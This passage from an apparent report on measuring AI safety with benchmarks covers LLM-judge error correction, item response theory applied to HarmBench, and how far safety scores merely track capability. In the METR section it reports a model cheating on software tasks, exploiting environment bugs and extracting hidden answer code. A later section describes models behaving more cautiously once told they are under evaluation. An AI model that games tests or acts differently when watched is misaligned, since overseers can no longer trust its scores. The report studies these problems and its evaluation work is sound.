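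Value-added scores are noisy, and each covers a teacher's whole year, while the models read only part of one lesson and had no video. These weaknesses could hide a real relationship between ratings and learning, but they don't easily explain why matching the experts would go with a worse relationship. Because the study concerns teaching, it can't show how well safety judges' scores track real harm. It does show that agreement with expert labels and a link to the outcome need separate evidence.

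### One model, three results

Sometimes the scoring rule matters more than any judge's errors. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

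The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
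|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Under the standard rule, the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model can complete honestly, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to get a passing mark by any means. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating relies on the remaining ones being representative, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures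 a robust measurement.

METR was right to publish all three, because a reader who saw only one could not tell how much the result depended on the scoring rule. Cheating also deserves its own score. For a company that wants to give the model access to its systems, how often the model breaks rules may matter more than its time horizon.

### Correcting and reporting judge scores

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. For unsafe answers, it is

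corrected rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

In the refusal example, (0.179 − 0.137)/(1 − 0.137 − 0.016) gives 5%, the true rate. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Because that sample is limited, the correction adds uncertainty.

If a judge flags 18 of 100 answers, Lee and colleagues' method with the 500 labels above gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 16% for the true share of unsafe answers. If the judge flags 18% of 10,000 answers, the interval still runs from about 0% to 9%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 labels. Labeling more answers by hand would therefore help more than running more prompts. For a model that is usually safe, most of the new labels should go to safe answers, since false positives cause nearly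 all the error.

The correction is much less reliable with a poor judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, focuses on the formula's denominator, Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the refusal example, J is 0.85. As J approaches 0, small calibration errors produce large errors in the corrected rate.

Reusing one calibration set for several models is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased on new data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Fiedler tested this with two judges grading biology answers from two models. One judge had a J of 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. In one of his comparisons, a shared calibration produced a confident but wrong ranking of the models.

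The same thing could happen with refusals. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate is 13.7% for model A, whose refusals discuss the danger at length, but only 5% for model B, whose refusals are short. Their true unsafe rates are 4% and 8%. The judge would label about 17% of A's responses and 12% of B's as unsafe. Correcting both figures with A's error rates would give 4% for A and less than zero for B, so the more dangerous model would appear safe. Each model therefore needs its own labelled sample, at least until the evaluator has shown that the judge's error rates are similar across the models.

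A panel of judges can help if its members make different mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that well-chosen panels agreed better with people and were harder to mislead, though apologies in the answers and the order of the answers still affected them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average score of several judges didn't clearly follow the human ratings, and on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong. Like human experts with the same training, models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them can't replace human labels.

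As with audits of benchmark items, evaluators should label a random sample of all answers by hand, including those the judge called safe. They should publish the judge's exact version and prompt, the cut-off, the number of attempts, and a table comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels for each model. Releasing the answers too would let other researchers rescore them under a different rule.

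## Whether one score measures one behaviour

Interpreting a score of 95% as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests assumes that a single tendency produced all 95 refusals. Evaluators can use the table of which models passed which items to test this assumption, without writing new items. The *Standards* would class these data as evidence of internal structure.

### Hard items and different behaviours

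Suppose a model passes 90% of a benchmark's single-turn items and 40% of its multi-step items. Multi-step harm may simply be harder to recognise, or handling it may depend on a different ability. Results from one model can't distinguish these explanations, but results from several can. If a second model scores 80% and 20%, and a third 60% and 5%, the models rank the same way on both kinds of item, and difficulty alone is enough to explain the gap. If a fourth scores 50% and 70%, it is the weakest on single-turn items and the strongest on multi-step items, so no single ranking of the four models fits both.

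Item response theory (IRT) turns this reasoning into statistics. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a test taker passes an item:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. "Ability" means whatever makes passing more likely, so on a refusal benchmark it is closer to a disposition than a skill. Statisticians usually set the scale so that the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

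A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination determines how fast that chance changes with ability. If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time, and one with an ability of −1 passes 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item separates the two models less well.

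If one attribute is enough, a model's θ should contain everything useful for predicting its answers. Statisticians can check this by giving each model several abilities:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ *a*ₖ(θₖ − *b*ₖ)))

The sum is over the abilities, also called factors or dimensions. In an exploratory version, every item may depend on every factor, and the software estimates the pattern of dependence. In a confirmatory version, the researcher assigns items to factors beforehand, for example single-turn items to one and multi-step items to another.

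Extra factors nearly always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them. To compare versions fairly, researchers therefore hide some answers, fit each version to the rest, and use it to predict the hidden ones. Log-loss measures the prediction error as the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the version gave to what happened, so lower is better. If it gave a pass a 90% chance, the loss for that answer is 0.11 when the AI model passes and 2.30 when it fails. Predicting 50% every time gives 0.69.

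### Saturation in HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, averages a model's scores on five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines the four that seem to test whether a model declines harmful requests. It starts from Borsboom's condition that a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists.

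Three of the four benchmarks were saturated, meaning that nearly every model passed nearly every item. Average pass rates were 92% to 94% on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest. In IRT, the information an item gives about a model is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of passing. An item that a model has a 93% chance of passing gives about a quarter as much information as an equally discriminating item with a 50% chance, and an item with a 99% chance gives about 4% as much.

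Saturated tests can still separate weaker models and reveal when a new model does badly. But they add almost nothing to a ranking of the models that pass, so most of the differences between models on refusal in HELM Safety come from the fourth benchmark, HarmBench, where the average pass rate is 0.67.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, argue that IRT can still separate models at the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their estimated abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the ability scale, which stretches differences already present in the raw scores. With 1,000 items, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and one failure, or odds of passing of about 22 to 1 and 999 to 1. IRT can't add information that the responses don't contain, and when a model fails only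 one item in 1,000, a single error by the judge can change its position.

### Testing HarmBench for a single attribute

HarmBench was the only benchmark that Stewart and colleagues could test item by item. They used 81 models and 398 items: 199 direct harmful requests (which HarmBench calls "standard"), 99 contextual requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two LLM judges had rated each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer passed only if both gave it the top mark.

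In their first check, which did not need item response theory (IRT), they calculated the correlation between passing each item and passing every other item. They then compared the main patterns in those correlations with patterns in random data that had the same pass rates. If the items measured one shared attribute plus noise, only one pattern should be stronger than chance, but several were.

They then hid a fifth of the answers at random, fitted each version of IRT to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits.

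| Version | Factors | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch (equal discrimination for all items) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, exploratory | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Rasch, items grouped by type of request | 3 | 0.263 |
| Two-parameter, items grouped by type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, items grouped by HarmBench's harm categories | 7 | 0.255 |

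The best one-factor version had a log-loss of 0.322, and using three factors cut this to 0.258. The typical probability given to the actual answer rose from about 72% to 77%. The reduction in log-loss is modest, but it was at least 0.060 in all five splits.

The 0.470 in the first row looks like a fitting problem. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a well-fitted two-parameter model should match the training answers at least as closely. The paper's fit statistics imply that this one matched them less closely. Comparing with 0.470 would therefore exaggerate the case for several factors, and Stewart and colleagues rightly use 0.322 instead. The two Rasch versions give a similar gap, 0.330 against 0.263.

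The number of factors is less certain than the conclusion that one is too few. Seven factors predicted only slightly better than three, and the difference was smaller than the variation between splits. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-factor model because it has fewer parameters.

Copyright items differ most from the rest. The copyright factor correlated 0.451 with the standard factor and 0.603 with the contextual one, while the standard and contextual factors correlated 0.785. Squaring these correlations, as Cronbach and Meehl did, gives a shared variance of about 62% for standard and contextual requests, 20% for copyright and standard, and 36% for copyright and contextual. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright items depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that never memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse.

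Removing the copyright items reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On the remaining items, separate factors for standard and contextual requests gave a log-loss of 0.278, against 0.293 for one factor, and did better in all five splits. Stewart and colleagues say this is evidence of some remaining structure but doesn't establish two distinct attributes. The small gap deserves some caution because their comparison used the two-parameter version, which had fitted badly on the full set, and didn't include a Rasch check.

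A defender of HarmBench could argue that hardly any test depends on exactly one attribute, and that school mathematics tests would fail such a check too. This partly justifies combining the standard and contextual items, because a model that does well on one kind usually does well on the other, so a combined score loses little information. It gives much less support for including the copyright items, which make up a quarter of the benchmark.

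Passing the check wouldn't prove that a single attribute exists either. If developers who carefully train their models to refuse weapons requests do the same for fraud requests, the two behaviours will be correlated across models, even if separate training produced each one.

### Differential item functioning

If a single refusal tendency determines whether a model passes an item, two models with the same tendency should have the same chance of passing, whoever built them. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. One group can do better overall without any item showing it. In HELM Safety, closed models passed 77.6% of HarmBench items on average and open models passed 50.7%, but Stewart and colleagues found no item that differed significantly between the groups after matching the models on ability.

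They also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. The main method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorts the models into three bands by estimated ability and compares the two developers' models within each band. Suppose six of eight OpenAI models in the middle band pass an item, but one of four Anthropic models does. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, which gives an odds ratio of 9. The test combines these comparisons across the bands.

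With 398 items, some large ratios will appear by chance. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme item in each. They flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than the recorded item in 95% of the simulations.

Matching models on their overall HarmBench score flagged 13 items. When the team scored standard, contextual and copyright items separately and matched models within each type, only one item remained flagged. A second method, based on logistic regression, flagged 17 items with overall matching and two with matching by type. When the team used HarmBench's seven harm categories instead of the three types, the main method flagged two items, both about cybercrime.

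The apparent developer effect probably arose because the overall score was a poor basis for matching models. Two models can have the same total even though one is strong on copyright and the other on direct requests. They will then differ on individual items, and the difference will look like an effect of the developer.

The drop from 13 to one overstates how much disappeared, because the cut-off is strict. At a separate 5% cut-off for each item, chance should flag about 20 of the 398. The test flagged 94 using the overall score and 50 using the three narrower ones. Stewart and colleagues also note that the narrower ability estimates come from the items being tested and can absorb a real difference between developers, so they don't claim that such differences are absent.

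Groups of 21 and 11 are very small for this method. In the invented example, one more pass by an Anthropic model would cut the odds ratio from 9 to 3. Models from one developer also share training methods, so they aren't independent test takers. The scores include any errors made by the two LLM judges, and counting every score below perfect as a failure treats a slightly imperfect answer the same as a fully harmful one. HarmBench's own classifier might have produced a different pattern. The study covers one release of one leaderboard, and the newest dated model in it is GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

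### Shorter tests and unusual answers

Other researchers have mostly used IRT to test models with fewer items. Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a model an item, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and then picks the item that would be most informative at that ability. Spagliardi and colleagues applied this method to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which Zeng and colleagues built from regulations and company policies, six of the 5,694 prompts ranked ten new models in nearly the same order as the full set did (rank correlation 0.91).

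The reduction in test items varied by benchmark. On HarmBench, randomly chosen items did just as well as those the adaptive method chose. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection needed fewer items than the adaptive method to reach a correlation of 0.90.

A short test can reproduce a longer test's ranking without covering the same content. Six prompts can cover only a few of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories. A developer could use the short version to check many stages of training with little computation, but a regulator who wants to know how a model handles a particular category needs the full benchmark.

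The method also assumes that a benchmark measures a single attribute, which the HarmBench audit put in doubt. Spagliardi and colleagues found that estimated abilities ranked models almost exactly as raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks. But a single ability estimate will usually follow the total score even when the total mixes several behaviours, so this agreement doesn't show that one attribute is enough. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be one trait and recommend versions of the method with several dimensions.

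In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the ability of up to 192 models on each of eight safety benchmarks, then looked for factors behind the eight estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but warn that the names only summarise which benchmarks group together. Their statistical criteria differed on whether two or three factors were best, but all ruled out a single factor.

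The contextual-harm factor rests on just two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two that the team scored by matching phrases in the answers. The factor may therefore partly reflect the scoring method, not just the behaviour it is named for.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also measured how unstable item statistics are with so few models. They split the models into halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding mild assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An author who drops items because of IRT statistics from 80 models may be acting on noise.

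IRT can also show when a score describes a particular model badly. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on all HarmBench items and sometimes on only some. A person-fit statistic, which detects improbable patterns, flagged 90% of the runs where models changed only in their weakest category and 97% of those where a trigger phrase set off the change. It flagged only 35% of the runs where models became more cautious throughout, because their answers resembled those of an ordinary, stricter model. The cut-off also flagged 10% of unaltered models, and a model trained to hide the change might be harder to detect.

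### When unlike items belong in one score

A score can be useful without measuring a single attribute. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of measurement. In reflective measurement, the attribute causes the answers, as melancholia causes tiredness and low mood, so the items should correlate and any one can be replaced. In formative measurement, the items together define the thing measured. Income, education and occupation, for example, make up socio-economic status and may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. Item response theory (IRT) almost always assumes reflective measurement.

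*The Apgar score and race* (Jackson, 2025) describes the Apgar score for newborn babies as formative. One minute and five minutes after birth, staff give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (skin colour, pulse, response to stimulation, muscle activity and breathing) and add the points. The anaesthesiologist Virginia Apgar designed the score around 1950 to compare obstetric techniques and make doctors pay attention to newborns. In her data, babies delivered by caesarean section averaged 8.0 when the mother had spinal anaesthesia and 5.0 when she had general anaesthesia.

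The total Apgar score can be useful even if the signs it adds up don't correlate with one another. It needs signs that matter, a sensible number of points for each, and evidence that the total is related to something important. Apgar compared the scores with deaths and found far more deaths among babies who scored 0 to 2 than among those who scored 8 to 10.

Problems arose when researchers and lawyers treated the total Apgar score as a single property of the individual child, using it to diagnose past lack of oxygen and explain later intelligence or behaviour. American professional bodies have warned against such uses since 1986, and in 2015 they called it inappropriate to predict an individual's neurological outcome from the score. Jackson considers treating the score as a single construct more worrying than its better-known flaw, the description of healthy babies as "pink".

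It isn't always clear whether a scale is reflective or formative. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* discusses scales for drug withdrawal in newborns. Withdrawal causes the symptoms, which suggests a reflective scale, but the symptoms vary so much between infants that the items correlate weakly. The paper concludes that a formative model fits better.

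A benchmark author can therefore answer Stewart and colleagues by calling HarmBench a formative index of several things a model should decline. This is a reasonable position, but it gives up the claim that the score measures one tendency. The author must also justify the choice of items and weights on other grounds, because correlations cannot justify them. Dropping items that look redundant is no longer harmless, since each may cover something that no other item does.

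### What a composite safety score can support

Even a formative composite is misleading if its parts cancel each other out. Suppose one model refuses every request and another refuses none. The first scores 100% on a test of harmful requests and 0% on a test of harmless requests that a model should answer, and the second scores the reverse. Both average 50%, although they behave in opposite ways and neither is useful.

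Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. The models' ranking on 25 selected items had a correlation of 0.79 with their ranking on this average. When the team reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing raised all three scores, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average is a worse measure of safety because it measures strictness, and a model that refuses everything would come first. The team's forum post, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, adds that an average can count the same behaviour several times when a suite contains similar benchmarks.

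Unequal strengths can also cancel out in a single score. The table again uses the company whose standard gives direct requests (A) a weight of 0.30, hidden requests (B) 0.30 and harm with tools (C) 0.40.

| Model | A | B | C | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| R | 60% | 65% | 20% | 45.5% |

The composite supports the claim that P and Q meet the standard equally well under these weights, but not that they are equally safe to connect to an email account, because P fails three-quarters of the items on harm with tools. The tie also depends on the weights. If C counted for half and the other two for a quarter each, Q would score 70% and P 62.5%.

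Q's lead over R is more robust because Q does better in all three areas. It ranks higher under any positive weights, however people rate the severity of each harm. An author can look for such pairs before defending a set of weights, and can recalculate the other rankings under several plausible sets.

A composite score also can't rule out a serious weakness, since a high score in one area can offset a very low one in another. Setting a minimum score for each area prevents this. With a minimum of 50%, P would fail and Q would pass, despite their equal totals.

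Reporting the area scores beside the total lets readers set their own minimum for each area. Each area score needs enough items to be reliable and, like the total, may measure more than one attribute. Area C's score, for example, might combine a model's refusal to send phishing emails with its failure to notice that a command would delete someone's files.

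## Whether tests of the same behaviour agree

A benchmark's author can also compare its scores with scores on other benchmarks. Two tests of refusal should rank models in a similar order, and a test of general knowledge should rank them differently. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same construct convergent evidence, and they call weaker agreement with tests of other constructs discriminant evidence. A refusal benchmark needs both, because a benchmark that agrees with every other test probably measures something they all depend on, such as general ability.

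### Several behaviours, each measured several ways

Tests may also agree because they share a method. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike pointed out a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. The most likely explanation is that raters who thought well of a teacher gave that teacher high marks for everything.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can affect the scores. They propose measuring each of several traits by several methods and correlating every set of scores with every other.

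The table shows an invented matrix of this kind. A laboratory has tested many models for refusing harmful requests, protecting private information and avoiding social bias. It tested each behaviour once with multiple-choice questions and once with open prompts, where an LLM judge scored the answers.

| | Refusal, choice | Privacy, choice | Bias, choice | Refusal, judge | Privacy, judge | Bias, judge |
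|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, choice | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Privacy, choice | 0.50 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Bias, choice | 0.40 | 0.30 | (0.85) | | | |
| Refusal, judge | **0.65** | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.92) | | |
| Privacy, judge | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.15 | 0.50 | (0.90) | |
| Bias, judge | 0.25 | 0.15 | **0.30** | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.86) |

Brackets mark each test's reliability. The bold figures are correlations between two tests of the same behaviour that use different methods. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

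- The bold figures should be clearly above zero and reasonably large. Refusal (0.65) and privacy (0.60) qualify, but bias (0.30) is doubtful.
- Each bold figure should exceed the correlations between tests that differ in both behaviour and method. All three do, since the highest such correlation for bias is 0.25.
- Each should also exceed the correlations between tests of different behaviours that share a method. Refusal and privacy pass. Bias fails, because its judged test correlates 0.45 with the judged test of refusal.
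- The behaviours should relate to one another in the same way whatever the method. Here refusal and privacy always correlate most, and privacy and bias least.

In the matrix, refusal and privacy correlate 0.50 when the tests share a method and 0.30 when they don't, so sharing a method adds roughly 0.20 to the correlation if the tests are equally reliable.

Campbell and Fiske found that most published matrices did badly. In a study from 1934, pupils rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, but the two measures of courtesy correlated only 0.13. A test can also fail by agreeing too closely with tests of something else. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike reported that parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a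 test of mental alertness, which was little evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between very similar methods, and validity is agreement between very different ones. If two refusal benchmarks use the same prompts and judge, their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

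### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

AI researchers can't fill in a complete matrix of safety tests and formats, because nobody has written every test in every format. They also have no proven benchmark to compare new ones with. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, therefore compared groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. The models came from 31 families, and the open ones ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

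The team took a short description of each benchmark's purpose from the paper that introduced it and gave benchmarks with similar descriptions the same label. They used existing categories from HELM, Stanford's wider collection of language-model tests, where there were any. The four capability labels were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The seven safety labels were refusal, over-refusal (declining harmless requests), safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour.

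The team then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the score range, too small a gap for the rankings to mean much. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM's published results because models answered in the wrong format. In one of these, bAbI, 52 of 1,000 questions needed a two-word answer although the instructions called for one word, and 47 models failed all 52. Three models have only six possible orders, so other faulty benchmarks could have matched HELM's order by chance and gone unnoticed. The team had also left out multi-turn tests to save computation, so the results don't cover multi-step harm.

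For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between the two benchmarks' rankings of the models. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

They also compared answers to individual items on the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring, using the Rasch model from item response theory. They fitted it to each pair of benchmarks twice, once with a single latent trait for each AI model across both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each benchmark. They then used both fits to predict the 20% of answers they had held back, and scored the predictions by AUC. This is the probability that a fit gives a randomly chosen pass a higher chance of passing than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. A larger gain in AUC from using separate traits is stronger evidence that the two benchmarks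 measure different things.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed less than capability benchmarks with the same label, by 0.29 on average. Many pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection tests had correlations near or below zero. A buyer comparing two models could easily get opposite rankings from two bias benchmarks.

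Capability benchmarks agreed with one another regardless of what they were labelled as measuring. Outside summarisation, two reasoning tests agreed no better than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did. These benchmarks therefore have convergent but not discriminant evidence, much like the social intelligence test. Ethics benchmarks shared a trait with capability benchmarks about as well as capability benchmarks did with one another.

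The gains in AUC are small, and their published confidence intervals are too narrow. The intervals come from resampling the items but not the models, so they don't show how much the figures would change with another 53 models. The broad pattern seems more reliable, since the gap between capability and safety labels doesn't depend on old models. It was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 later ones.

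### Refusal against over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal were the most clearly separated behaviours. With both scored so that higher is better, their average correlation was −0.42, so models that decline more harmful requests also tend to decline more harmless ones. This is good discriminant evidence because the two behaviours are measured in nearly the same way. On OR-Bench, for example, the same judge scores answers to both kinds of request, yet models that rank high on one still tend to rank low on the other.

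The item-level gain of 0.062 is harder to interpret. A shared trait in the Rasch model can only raise the chance of passing on both benchmarks, so the model can't represent scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason when they compared them with capability tests. Unless the over-refusal scores were also reversed, a large gain would appear even if a single tendency, strictness, drove both scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found such a strictness factor in their safety benchmarks. But a correlation of −0.42 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a model's score on one test can't replace its score on the other.

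### When format counts for more than the concept

Desai and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks agree because they share a scoring format. Using pairs of all the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they regressed each pair's correlation on whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key and free answers scored by an LLM judge.

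The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a label. When the team grouped formats only into LLM-judged and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to −0.058, so sharing a label no longer made benchmarks more alike.

The sample can't fully separate the two explanations. LLM judges produced nine of the ten refusal scores and none of the reasoning or comprehension scores, so the judge-scored tests are almost the same set as the refusal tests. Reasoning and comprehension tests also agree with one another despite their different labels, which further lowers the label's apparent effect. The one refusal test without a judge, SG-Bench's multiple-choice task, ranked models more as other multiple-choice tests do. This fits the format explanation, but it is only one benchmark.

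Replacing the judge Qwen3-30B with Llama-3.3-70B on four benchmarks did not change the result. This rules out a quirk of one judge as the explanation, but not errors that language-model judges share.

The bias benchmarks offer a fairer test because several of them score gender and race separately. If gender bias is a single trait, a model's gender score on BBQ should resemble its gender score on DecodingTrust, another bias test. The team instead found that gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than gender scores or race scores did across benchmarks. The average difference was 0.72. Models that avoid one stereotype may well avoid others, which would explain the agreement within a benchmark but not why benchmarks disagree about the same kind of bias.

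### What BBQ accuracy measures

Developers often rely on BBQ for the social-bias results in their model releases. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

In their sample item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable". The last is correct because the text doesn't mention how strong either person is. A model might choose John because it associates strength with men or because it reads carelessly, and the accuracy score would be the same either way.

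To find out which kind of test BBQ resembles, the team calculated

relabelling statistic = average correlation with reasoning tests − average correlation with other bias tests

The team averaged the absolute values of the correlations, because a strong negative correlation also shows that two tests are related. For BBQ accuracy the statistic was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The team had reason to expect this because BBQ grouped with reasoning tests in a 2023 factor analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues.

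The BBQ score also averages two kinds of question. In ambiguous questions, such as the gym item, the text doesn't give the answer, while in the others it does, for instance by adding that Maria lifts heavier weights. The second kind is close to ordinary reading comprehension, so a less biased model has little advantage on it if it reads poorly. Some of the link with reasoning could therefore come from mixing the two kinds, and developers should report their scores separately.

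For DecodingTrust's fairness test, the same statistic, comparing knowledge with bias, was 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24). The test asks whether a person of a given age, sex, race and education earns over $50,000, and compares the answers across groups. More knowledgeable models do worse on it, perhaps because they know more about real pay inequalities. The team chose this benchmark after seeing that it correlated strongly with knowledge tests in the same data, so the result may be somewhat inflated. For contrast, the team also tested OR-Bench's over-refusal score, which resembled other over-refusal tests much more than any capability test.

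### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* how many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that the model is more truthful.

They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then extracted the first principal component, the weighted mix of scores along which the models differ most. It accounted for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used each model's position along it as its capabilities score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning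 safer.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | Comparison for the ambiguous questions | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
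| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The team treats anything below 0.40 as low, and concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Correlations with the computing power used in training were similar, such as 0.80 for MT-Bench.

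The scoring formula can create such a link. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If model A is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and model B is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. If A's confidence dropped to 85%, it would no longer be calibrated but would still score better than B, at 0.06. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated 0.20. A developer who reports the Brier score as evidence of calibration is mostly reporting accuracy.

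### Objections to the safetywashing result

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned scores at random would measure nothing, but its correlation with capability would also be about zero.

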